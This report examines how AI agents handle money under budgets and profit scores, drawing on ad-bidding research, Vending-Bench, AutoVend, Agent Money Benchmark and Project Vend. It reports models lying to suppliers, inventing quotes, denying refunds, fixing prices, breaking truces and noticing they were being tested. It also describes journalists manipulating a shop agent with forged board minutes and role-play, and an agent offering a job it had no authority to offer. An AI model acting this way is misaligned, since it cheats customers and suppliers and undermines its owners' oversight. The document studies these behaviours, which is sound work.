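The rewards for each step added up to what the advertiser wanted, and bidding stopped when the budget ran out, so an agent that learned perfectly would have discovered that spending early lowered the day's total. But large early rewards shaped the agent's first estimates, and an agent that always spends in the morning rarely finds out what a dollar could buy in the evening. Wu and colleagues instead scored each action by the highest full-day total from any day when the agent had taken that action in that situation. This raised the result to 89.3%. They prove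 that, if the day contains no randomness and always starts the same way, an optimal policy under the new reward is also optimal under the old one. They decided against subtracting a penalty for spending because finding the right weight takes a lot of trial and error.

Group-relative training of language models already gives every action the score of the whole rollout, which should make this trap less likely. A developer could bring it back by adding a bonus for each useful purchase to help an agent learn a long task.

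In the main comparison, on 500 campaigns, the agent reached 92.4% of the hindsight optimum, compared with 80.7% for a simple rule based on remaining time and money, 79.1% for an earlier reinforcement learning method, and 52.6% for a fixed λ. Most of the gain came from adapting λ. The earlier learning method did about as well as the agent when the initial λ was within 20% of the right value. When the initial λ was at least 160% too high, the agent reached 90.4% and the fixed λ 29.1%. On a second dataset, the agent won 4.3% more clicks than the earlier learning method.

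Later work shows that an agent can learn to pace its spending well without learning to be thrifty. *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Safin, Khirianova et al., 2026) applies group-relative training to the same problem. Its agent adjusts how strongly an existing pacing rule reacts to its forecast of leftover money, and learns by comparing 16 simulated attempts at the same campaign. The standard reward is the number of clicks, so unspent money earns no reward. On one dataset, the agent won 7,764 clicks, compared with 7,669 for the rule alone and 7,179 for a conventional feedback controller.

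But the agent paid an average of 43.90 per click, while the controller paid 22.88. These averages imply that the agent spent about twice as much in total for 8% more clicks, or roughly 300 for each of the 585 extra clicks. The reward counts only clicks, so this isn't a fault by that standard, but an advertiser who wanted a good return would probably prefer the controller.

### An enforced budget with a graded target

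Advertisers often add a second limit, a target for the average cost of a conversion. NeurIPS's *Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Auctions*, a competition held at a machine learning conference in 2024, put both limits into one scoring rule. It ran on the AuctionNet simulator and attracted more than 1,500 teams. The simulator ignores any bid that exceeds the remaining budget, which is a cutoff. A program can miss the cost target, but its score falls:

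score = conversions × min(1, (target cost / actual cost)^β)

Gao, Jiang and colleagues, who won one of the competition's tracks, give β as 2 in *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025). Su and colleagues describe 3 as typical. Gao and colleagues also explain that the two limits work differently because the platform can always stop an advertiser from spending money it doesn't have, but nobody knows the true cost per conversion until the period is over.

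Suppose the target is $10 per conversion and a program has bought 100 conversions for $1,000, for a score of 100. If it buys ten more at $13 each, its average cost per conversion rises to $10.27 and its score to 104.2, even though it now misses its target. At $16 each, the score would fall to 98.9. With β at 2, a program exactly on target can raise its score by buying a few more conversions, as long as each costs less than 1.5 times the target.

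The rule is even looser when a program's average cost is below the target. A program that has bought 100 conversions at $8 each can pay $210 for one more and still average $10, and its score rises from 100 to 101. Because the target limits only the average cost, a program that buys cheaply early in the day can make a very wasteful purchase later.

A designer can prevent this by stating what a conversion is worth and counting the money left over. If a conversion is worth $10 and *v* is the chance of getting one, the program maximises the sum of 10*v* − *c* within the budget. The same derivation then gives a best bid of 10*v*/(1 + λ). When money is plentiful, λ is zero and the program bids 10*v*, so it never pays more than $10 per expected conversion. It bids less when money is scarce. This method combines a strict limit with a price on all spending, as described earlier, and needs the same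 information from the client.

When a bidding program has several targets, the usual score multiplies the total value by the smallest of the penalty factors. *C2* (2026), a bidding method, uses this score in its tests. If a program already misses one target badly, slightly missing another doesn't lower its score further.

Agents trained with a graded penalty can still miss their cost targets. Chiappa and Wang trained three versions of a standard reinforcement learning agent on AuctionNet data. All three overshot on the dataset where conversions are more frequent, with conversions costing roughly 10% to 23% more than the target, and one overshot on the other dataset. The agent that imitated a planner with full knowledge of the day scored 21% higher than the best alternative on the first dataset and used 99% of its budget, but its conversions still cost about 2% more than the target. All of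 these agents stayed within their budgets only because the simulator enforced them. Chiappa and Wang acknowledge that a penalty in the objective can't guarantee compliance with the cost target.

Some current methods take the limits out of the reward and handle them by direct calculation. With both a budget and a cost target, the best bid is still the value of the impression times a single multiplier. In *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling*, Yang, Zuo and Kim (2026) train a model to predict how total cost and total conversions for the rest of the period would change with that multiplier. A simple calculation then finds one multiplier that would just use up the budget and another that would just meet the target, and the program bids with the smaller. It repeats this at every step with updated figures.

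This method scored 33.88 on AuctionNet, compared with 31.43 for the best alternative. The researchers also tested it with rivals that had 10% more money or an advertiser that lowered the target by 20%. Under these changes, its violation rate rose from 6.5% to 9.8%. The rate rose from 10.8% to 28.7% for a model that learned to bid from past campaigns, with the limits included in the result it was asked to achieve. Like the planner that blocks tool calls that would exceed the budget, this design separates forecasting from enforcement, so a developer can trace a violation to a bad forecast.

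The agent also needs its remaining budget as a separate input. A target of 50 more conversions doesn't indicate whether $500 or $200 is left to win them. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-Bid*, therefore give their agent two running totals, the value still required and the cost still allowed. If the agent overspends, the second total shrinks faster than the first, and the agent bids more cautiously. They tested the method on recorded data and in a live advertising system.

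### Ad slots and other purchases

Automated ad buying shows that agents can learn to spread real spending over time under a cap by using a price for money, meaning the minimum value they require from each dollar. A purchasing agent with a monthly budget for office supplies faces a similar problem and could use the same method, comparing each order's value per dollar with that price and correcting the price as the month goes on. However, it would have far fewer chances to correct the price than a program that takes part in thousands of auctions a day.

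A purchasing agent's mistakes would also be larger relative to its budget. In one sample record from AuctionNet, an advertiser with a budget of 6,500 pays 0.27 for an ad slot, or about 1/24,000 of the budget. A single purchase that small can't do much harm, so good average performance is a reasonable goal for ad buying. But an agent that buys a $95 monitor on a $100 budget spends nearly all of it on one purchase.

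A bidding program also gets its estimates of value from an outside source. Su and colleagues assume for simplicity that these estimates are accurate, but in practice they sometimes aren't. The 2018 agent tended to do worse than its predecessor on campaigns with poor click predictions. A shopping agent has to judge value itself, partly from descriptions written by sellers who want it to buy.

The platform handles most of the other checks. In AuctionNet, an advertiser pays for a slot only if the ad appears, and the simulator calculates every charge. The program never receives a duplicate invoice or chooses between an honest seller and a fraudulent one, so training does not reward it for checking deliveries or bills.

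The bidding program also does not have to ask before spending, because the advertiser has authorised the whole budget and usually wants it used. *Lightweight Auto-bidding based on Traffic Prediction in Live Advertising* (2025) lists the share of the budget spent among its performance measures. It would be a mistake to score shopping agents this way.

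## Business simulations scored on the final bank balance

An agent that runs a simulated business has to find sellers, negotiate prices and answer complaints, which an ad-buying program never does. The agent's score is the money it has on the last day. The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs. It evaluates finished models, so it shows how they behave when only profit counts. There is much less evidence about what profit scoring would teach a model during training.

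### A year with one vending machine

The agent starts the simulated year with $500 and an empty machine. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders drinks and snacks, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the money. Some suppliers are honest but open with a high price, while others try to cheat. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all, and customers write to demand refunds. Epoch AI lists these complications among the changes from the first version of the test. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

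The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent can't pay for ten days in a row. The fee comes to $730 over a year, so an agent that only holds on to its $500 runs out of money after 250 days. The fee fixes the problem in the single-monitor case, where an agent scored on profit did best by buying nothing.

The prompt tells the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance and says that nothing else will count. The score is the average over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. Claude Opus 5's July 2026 record of $11,182 is less than a fifth of that.

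A dollar is worth more to the agent early in the year than at the end. Suppose $100 of stock sells for $150 within a month. If the agent wastes $100 in the first month, when it can't yet afford to fill the machine, it also loses the $50 profit and whatever it would have earned by reinvesting it. Wasting $100 in the last week loses only the $100. The shadow price of money therefore starts high and falls towards one dollar per dollar, without the designer having to set it.

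### Counting unsold stock

Vending-Bench 2 counts only cash. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, also count stock. Their simulation puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan, chooses from 1,372 products and has 180 days. Its score is:

net assets = cash + sum over all products of (unit cost × unexpired units held)

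Units count wherever they are, even in transit from the supplier, so buying stock doesn't change the score. Selling above cost raises it, and rent, staff visits, fines and expired goods lower it.

The two scores can reward opposite decisions near the end of a run. Suppose an agent with a week left can buy $300 of drinks and expects to sell half of them for $200. Its bank balance would fall by $100, but its net assets would rise by $50, because the unsold half still counts as $150. The agent should therefore let its shelves run down in the last weeks if it is scored on cash, which suits a business that is about to close, and keep them stocked if it is scored on net assets, which suits one that will carry on.

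Valuing stock at cost also has a weakness, as one run shows. The model Kimi K3 kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, some of which had stopped selling. By day 169 it had 2,158 unexpired units of one such product in the warehouse, and it ordered 80 more. At 0.03 yuan per unit per day, the extra units added about 20 yuan in warehouse rent before the run ended. The score still counted them at their full purchase price, although a real owner would have been left with unsold goods.

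EcoGym, a 2026 set of three simulated economies, also scores its vending business by net worth, but it scores freelance work by income and an online platform by daily active users. Shi and colleagues describe RetailBench, in which an agent runs a supermarket with ageing stock, delayed deliveries and limited cash flow. Cash flow matters separately from net worth because an agent can own plenty of stock and still lack the cash to pay a bill due today.

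### Haggling, waste and empty shelves

Unlike a spending cap, profit scoring rewards haggling, because each dollar off a supplier's price adds a dollar to the final balance. When Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record from $5,478 to about $8,018 in February 2026, Andon Labs credited its negotiating, pricing and network of suppliers. The company also said, in comments quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, that it was the first model to go back to its notes to check which suppliers had been good.

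Poor checking can also lower the balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", more than Opus 4.6 had earned in an average year. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and its final balances were much lower. A profit score penalizes bad checking only by as much as the frauds cost, which is why the most profitable model in E-Commerce Bench could be among the worst at avoiding them.

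A low balance can also have causes other than carelessness with money. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7. This filled its memory faster, so it had to compress its history more than twice as often. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects Opus 4.8 was forgetting things.

AutoVend shows a kind of waste that a spending cap would not prevent. Each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. In one run, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash visited a campus machine on two consecutive days and added just four items the second time. The machine had made 5.14 yuan in gross profit between the visits, so the second visit lowered net assets by more than the machine had earned.

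| Agent | Final net assets, thousand yuan | Stock wasted | Shelf space filled | Gain in yuan per dollar of AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 0.60% | 88.9% | 1,117 |
| Rule-based program | 210.97 | 0.17% | 64.7% | not applicable |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 0.27% | 60.7% | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 1.85% | 82.4% | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 0.16% | 32.5% | 3,235 |
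| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 0.60% | 42.3% | 1,920 |

Every agent made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple program that forecasts demand from the last 30 days of sales and restocks every week. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock but earned less than half as much as the program, because its typical machine was completely empty one day in four. An agent trained only to avoid waste could also leave its machines empty. The profit score avoids this problem because both missed sales and expired stock lower it.

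But the total can also hide a large mistake. By the researchers' estimate, GPT-6.1 Sol's prices cost it about 30 yuan per machine per day compared with better ones. Over 20 machines and 180 days, that would add up to roughly 109,000 yuan, more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 had at the end. (This estimate is only as good as the simulator's assumptions about how customers respond to prices, which the researchers didn't check against real data. They did check its predictions of sales volume.)

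The score also excludes the cost of running the agent. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek and gained about 2.9 times as much. The figures in the table imply that it cost about $240 per run, which is small compared with its gain of 269,000 yuan. It was therefore still the better choice for this business, though it might not be for a single machine.

### Ruin and the size of one stake

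An average over five runs doesn't penalise risk. An agent that ends one run with $40,000 and four with nothing has the same average as an agent that ends all five with $8,000, but an owner with only one business would much prefer the second agent. The bankruptcy rule gives an agent some reason to keep a reserve, because a run that ends early earns nothing more, but the score includes no extra penalty for going bankrupt.

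Limiting the size of each purchase is a cruder way to prevent ruin. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin et al., 2025) tested such a limit with a simulated slot machine. Each model started with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so a dollar bet returned 90 cents on average and the best strategy was not to play. In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100.

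With fixed bets, three of the four models never went bankrupt, and the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went bankrupt in about 3% of games. When the models chose their own bets, the bankruptcy rate ranged from about 6% for GPT-4.1 mini to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Much of this is arithmetic. A model that starts with $100 and bets $10 at a time has to lose at least ten bets to go bankrupt, and the chance of losing the first ten is 0.7^10, or just under 3%. A model that bets the whole $100 at once has a 70% chance of going bankrupt on that bet. The fixed stake gave the models time to stop, but it didn't make the bet any better or teach them to recognise a bad one. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and today's would probably do better.

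The equivalent for a purchasing agent is a limit on each order as well as on the total. With a limit of $100 per order, Opus 4.8 could not have paid $9,000 to a fraudulent supplier in one transfer. It would have needed 90 orders, which somebody might have noticed. The limit would also have prevented the agent from placing large legitimate orders, which is a drawback for a business that buys in bulk.

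### Refunds, cartels and broken truces

Opus 4.6 earned its record partly through deceit. It told a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar that a refund was on its way, then decided not to send it. It also lied to suppliers and got a price cut of about 40%, according to Claude World, a site that summarises Andon Labs' findings. A discount adds the same amount to the final bank balance whether the agent won it with a real rival offer or an invented one.

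Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena. Several models each operate a vending machine at the same location, and they can email, trade with and pay one another. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in the Arena and sent rivals to expensive suppliers.

Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs found no deception or attempts to gain power over rivals in its runs. It still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors. In one case it considered whether another agent might report it, then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% anyway. When it refused to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had said it refused because integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

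The next model was a partial step back. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 invented a competing quote in a negotiation and planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

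This conduct didn't bring higher profits. In the single-player test, Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting, and in the Arena it finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in those runs. It had also beaten Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes that account from Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, but he was citing Andon Labs' own results.

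The July 2026 contest drew the most attention, and some reports mixed up the results. Opus 5 set its record average in the single-player test, which has no rivals and therefore no truces to break. In the Arena, a separate competitive event, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400. Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic attributes the record to the competitive version, which wrongly suggests that it depended on broken truces.

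Sol didn't win honestly either. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest machine, so Sol could expect most of the sales by giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin. When Opus 5 matched the cut, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it.

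Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week. It also offered a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting on the most profitable items. It turned down one price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but also proposed dividing the products among the machines, which can violate the same law.

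The number of broken agreements is an awkward measure of conduct, because price-fixing agreements harm customers and breaking them lowers prices. The agent's fault is making a promise it intends to break, and the count doesn't show how often that happened.

Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty for doing so. Sol's refunds came to about $109 per run, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance, so a model could pay refunds and still win. But each refund lowered Sol's score, so training on that score alone would push a model slightly away from paying them.

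### The prompt, the rivals and the simulation

Several features of these tests could produce ruthless behaviour by themselves. One is the prompt, which encourages it. A person told to do whatever it takes to win a board game might bluff and break alliances without being dishonest in daily life. AutoVend's prompt tells the agent only to maximise net assets, but AutoVend can't serve as a comparison because none of its 18 tools lets the agent write to a supplier, a rival or a customer. The Manager Coercion Benchmark, cited by TechRepublic, provides some evidence that instructions matter. An explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

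The Arena adds a second incentive because the models' task was to make more money than their rivals. When only the ranking counts, a model benefits as much when a rival loses a dollar as when it earns one itself. It therefore has a reason to send a competitor to an expensive supplier, even if doing so brings in no sales. An ordinary purchasing agent does not have this incentive to harm others.

The Arena also had no enforcement. Every message to the address for complaints to management received the same automatic reply, and management never intervened.

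The models may not have taken the simulations seriously. Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in one. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes the AI ethicist Henry Shevlin, who says that current models have a good grasp of when they are being tested and thinks such scheming is less likely in released products. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 states that awareness of being evaluated is significant and "not always verbalized".

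This awareness could bias the results in either direction. If a model cheats only because it believes nobody in the simulation is real, it should behave better with real customers, so the tests would overstate the danger. But Opus 4.8 sometimes behaved well because it expected the simulation to punish misconduct, and a model like that could behave worse in a real shop where nobody checks. Lukas Petersson, who heads Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that models distinguish tests from reality as reliably as people distinguish video games from real life.

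Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 5 found the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. TechFeed points out that this assessment and the Arena measure different things, which can explain why their results seem to conflict. Anthropic used a standard audit, while the Arena combines a profit motive, rivals and weak oversight. A model that is honest in most conversations can still be dishonest under those conditions.

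The prompt and the missing enforcement can't explain the differences between models, though. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 competed under the same scoring rule, but only one of them lied to suppliers. The cause was already in the models when they started, presumably from their training.

### Training for business and for sales

A model learns very little about business from a single run. In AutoVend, GLM-5.3-Flash requested four units of a product for each of four machines when only three units were left in the warehouse. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent corrected its order. Five days later it made the same four requests, and they were rejected again. Assets also grew more slowly late in the run than early on in 13 of the 15 runs. A developer has to change a model's weights to find out what it learns from profit scoring.

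The nearest thing to such evidence from a vending business concerns Opus 4.8. Its predecessor's training had included a component on business skills and resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says the company dropped this component because it had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. In a post collected by Backlist, Petersson attributes the lower Vending-Bench results to this change, since poor resistance to adversarial agents was one of the failures Andon Labs had seen.

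If that is right, the same training had taught Opus 4.7 to negotiate hard, to avoid fraudulent suppliers and to lie, and removing it weakened all three. A developer would want to keep the first two. However, the two models differ in other ways, and it isn't clear that the component used a profit score. It could have rewarded successful negotiations, for example.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a training experiment that rewarded sales rather than profit. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real products from their descriptions. Simulated customers, played by another language model, read two competing pitches and chose one. In one method, the researchers then trained each small model to imitate the winning pitches. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch.

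In the main result, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The models had instructions to stick to the product description, but after training, one pitch said that a product was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention. Some of the pitches that customers preferred contained false claims, and training reinforced whatever the preferred pitches had in common, though nobody had rewarded false claims as such.

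This is direct evidence that rewarding commercial success can make a model less honest, and that an instruction to be truthful doesn't prevent it. It is weaker evidence about purchasing agents, because the models had no budget, paid no suppliers and kept no accounts. The models were also small, and another language model judged which pitches were deceptive.

The experiment also left out the later consequences of a lie. The customers never received the silicone product, so they couldn't return it or shop elsewhere next time. A longer simulation could charge the agent for such consequences. AutoVend does this for one offence by fining the agent 1,000 yuan for every expired item it sells, far more than it could earn on a snack. A fine that large makes honesty more profitable, but only for offences the simulator detects, and an invented quote in an email to a supplier is much harder to detect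 than an expiry date.

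## What agents do with real money

Vending-Bench 2 and AutoVend involve no real payments, but since 2025 several companies have given agents real money to spend, from a few cents for a data purchase to $100,000 for a shop. Most of these projects are demonstrations with one shop and nothing to compare it with. In the largest controlled test, agents kept to a budget much more reliably than they refused dishonest charges.

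### Data purchases worth a few cents

That test is Agent Money Benchmark, the source of the earlier example of a seller billing two agents twice for the same company filing. Chen and colleagues gave 12 models the same 80 payment tasks. In each task, a client wants an answer, such as the combined market value of several companies, and sets a budget for buying the data. The agent compares sellers, pays for share prices and filings, and submits its answer with an expense report. It pays in USDC, a digital currency backed by dollars, through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a single web request.

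The sellers are simulated, and some cheat. A seller may ask for a second payment for data the agent has already bought, quote more than its listed price, or deliver the wrong item. The researchers sorted the tasks by their main difficulty, which was calculation, staying within a budget, or dealing with dishonest sellers.

| Model | Calculation tasks passed (of 27) | Budget tasks passed (of 27) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Tasks with a payment or budget error (of 80) |
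|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 27 | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 | 27 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27 | 27 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 27 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| Beam 1.0 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 10 |
| GLM 5.3 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 19 | 25 | 12 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 27 | 7 | 12 |
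| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 2 | 26 |

Across all models, agents passed 304 of 324 budget runs (94%) but only 205 of 312 adversarial runs (66%). Seven models passed every budget task, and their adversarial scores range from 7 to 26 out of 26. The gap between the two scores is clearest for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which passed every budget task. Beam 1.0 failed four budget tasks but passed more than twice as many adversarial tasks as Sonnet.

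Sonnet 5.5 was the agent that paid the repeat charge in the earlier example, and Opus 5.5 was the one that refused. Across the benchmark, agents paid 52 of the 108 repeat charges that sellers requested. Five of the 12 models never paid twice for the same data. If the other seven each received about nine requests, as Sonnet and Opus did, they paid more than 80% of them. This looks like a stable trait that a model either has or lacks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to test for it before letting a model spend money.

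However, at least 7 of Sonnet's 19 adversarial failures had a cause other than a payment or budget error, since it made such errors in only 12 of its 80 tasks. The benchmark also fails runs for other reasons, such as a wrong answer or an incorrect expense report.

Of the 175 failed runs, the main cause was paying twice in 55, paying more than the listed price in another 55, and giving a wrong final answer in 25. The rest failed mainly because of bad deliveries, expired quotes, unapproved sellers, faulty expense reports or unfinished work. Overspending is not among the labels for the main cause, so going over the cap was at most a secondary problem. In the example with the repeat charge, the agent still had $0.012 left when it paid the extra $0.001, so a spending cap would not have stopped it. The agent could have found the mistake by checking its receipts.

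These results warrant caution. The sums are tiny, and an agent might check a second bill for $500 more carefully than one for a tenth of a cent. Each model attempted each task only once. BlockRun, the company that developed the benchmark, also runs the gateway through which the agents reached their models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The benchmark tested released models whose training differs and is largely undisclosed, so the results can't show whether any particular budget reward helped or hurt.

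### Agents that cost more than their purchases

A second part of the benchmark has 76 research questions with live data, and its results show that spending is a poor guide to the quality of the answer. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each bought three web searches and used the whole $0.030 budget looking for an investment pool that met the client's conditions. Sol scored 100 out of 100, while Luna concluded that no such pool existed and scored 0.

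In another case, the client said that the odds of a US interest-rate cut had jumped on a betting market and asked why. GPT-6 Astra spent $0.012 and found that the client was mistaken, because the odds that had moved were those of a rate increase. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent nearly twice as much and never checked the market for the relevant meeting.

The budgets cover only the data, which for most models was a small part of the cost. For Claude Fable 5.2, data cost an average of $0.0068 per question, and inference, the computing needed to run the model, cost $2.20. Across the 12 models, inference made up 58% to 99.9% of the research cost. A client who caps data purchases at six cents may therefore be limiting less than 1% of the bill.

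Chen and colleagues combine the two parts by estimating the waste per $100, with half spent on payment tasks and half on research. All the money spent on a failed payment task counts as waste, including the cost of inference. The cost of a research answer counts as waste in proportion to the marks it missed, so an answer that scores 80 out of 100 wastes 20% of its cost. Fable 5.2 has the lowest estimate, $21.0, nearly all of it from missed research marks, and GPT-6 Luna has the highest, $70.8. GPT-6.1 Sol would have the lowest estimate if payments made up more than about 83% of spending, and GPT-6 Astra would if they made up more than 97%.

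These figures are shares of cost, however, and can mislead a client who pays in dollars. Fable 5.2 wasted 39% of an average research cost of $2.21, or about $0.87 per question. Luna could not have wasted more than $0.026 per question, which was its entire cost, so a client who uses it mostly loses answers rather than money. The measure also counts a run's whole cost as wasted because of a duplicate payment of $0.001. This makes sense as a penalty for an unreliable buyer, but it greatly exceeds the money the seller took.

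### An office shop with a bankruptcy rule

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and charged an hourly fee for physical work.

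The agent's prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a limit: "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". This combines profit scoring with a hard limit on funds, but only as an instruction, because nobody had trained the model on the shop's results. The rule also didn't limit the loss from any single decision, so the agent could keep making bad deals while its balance was positive.

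The agent running the shop made many mistakes. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost. The shop's value fell most when the agent bought a lot of cubes to sell at a loss. It also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

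Customers talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic employees. The agent agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to give customers what they asked for, and suggests that reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions might eventually help.

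Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven other machines in the offices of several technology companies. They used six different models and had total sales of more than $14,000, but none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. In one promotion, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. It then agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000.

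In the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether the business could afford this, it calculated that it had promised about $493,000 of goods for $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders only after that question. An ordinary customer might have insisted on the deal.

Selling the store credit cost the shop nothing until customers redeemed it, so the usual budget controls, such as a spending cap or a bank balance, would not have shown a loss that day. A score based on net worth would have shown the loss if it counted what the shop owed to customers.

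### What the second phase changed

By December 2025 the office business no longer had many loss-making weeks and had opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes part of the improvement to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The developers hadn't trained either model to run a shop, but they had given the agent better tools, including a way to collect payment before ordering and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.

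They found that one of the most effective changes was to make the agent follow a procedure: it had to look up the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting either. The agent then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, and both were more realistic. This checking, which a budget limit does not require, came from a rule in the prompt.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, was supposed to stop Claudius from giving money away, but it helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so the second was a poor check on the first. A developer who wants an AI to review purchases should probably use a different model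 for the reviewer, or at least give it a different task.

The agents also came close to making deals with legal problems. Both were ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius offered a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

The models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. Anthropic also gave the agent no way to pay suppliers itself, so that a person would always check a purchase first. This safeguard makes the results less informative about autonomous spending.

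### Two newsrooms

Anthropic then let the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions for three weeks in late 2025. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the shop started with $1,000 and that the agent could make single purchases of up to $80 on its own.

Nearly 70 journalists tried to break the agent. According to the *Journal*'s own account, which To Vima republished, one reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with the first version to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all. Another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away, though the *Journal* later returned the PlayStation. By then the agent was more than $1,000 in the red.

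For a while, the second version, with the newer model and the chief executive, resisted giving things away. Then a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the executive's authority and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the document, accepted it, and made everything free again.

The purchase limit did little to prevent this, because the shop lost money by giving away things it had already bought. The PlayStation, however, cost several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably approved or placed the order, and human review did not stop a pointless purchase. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the agent might have lost track of its goals as the conversation outgrew its memory. The model also had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic offers to the public.

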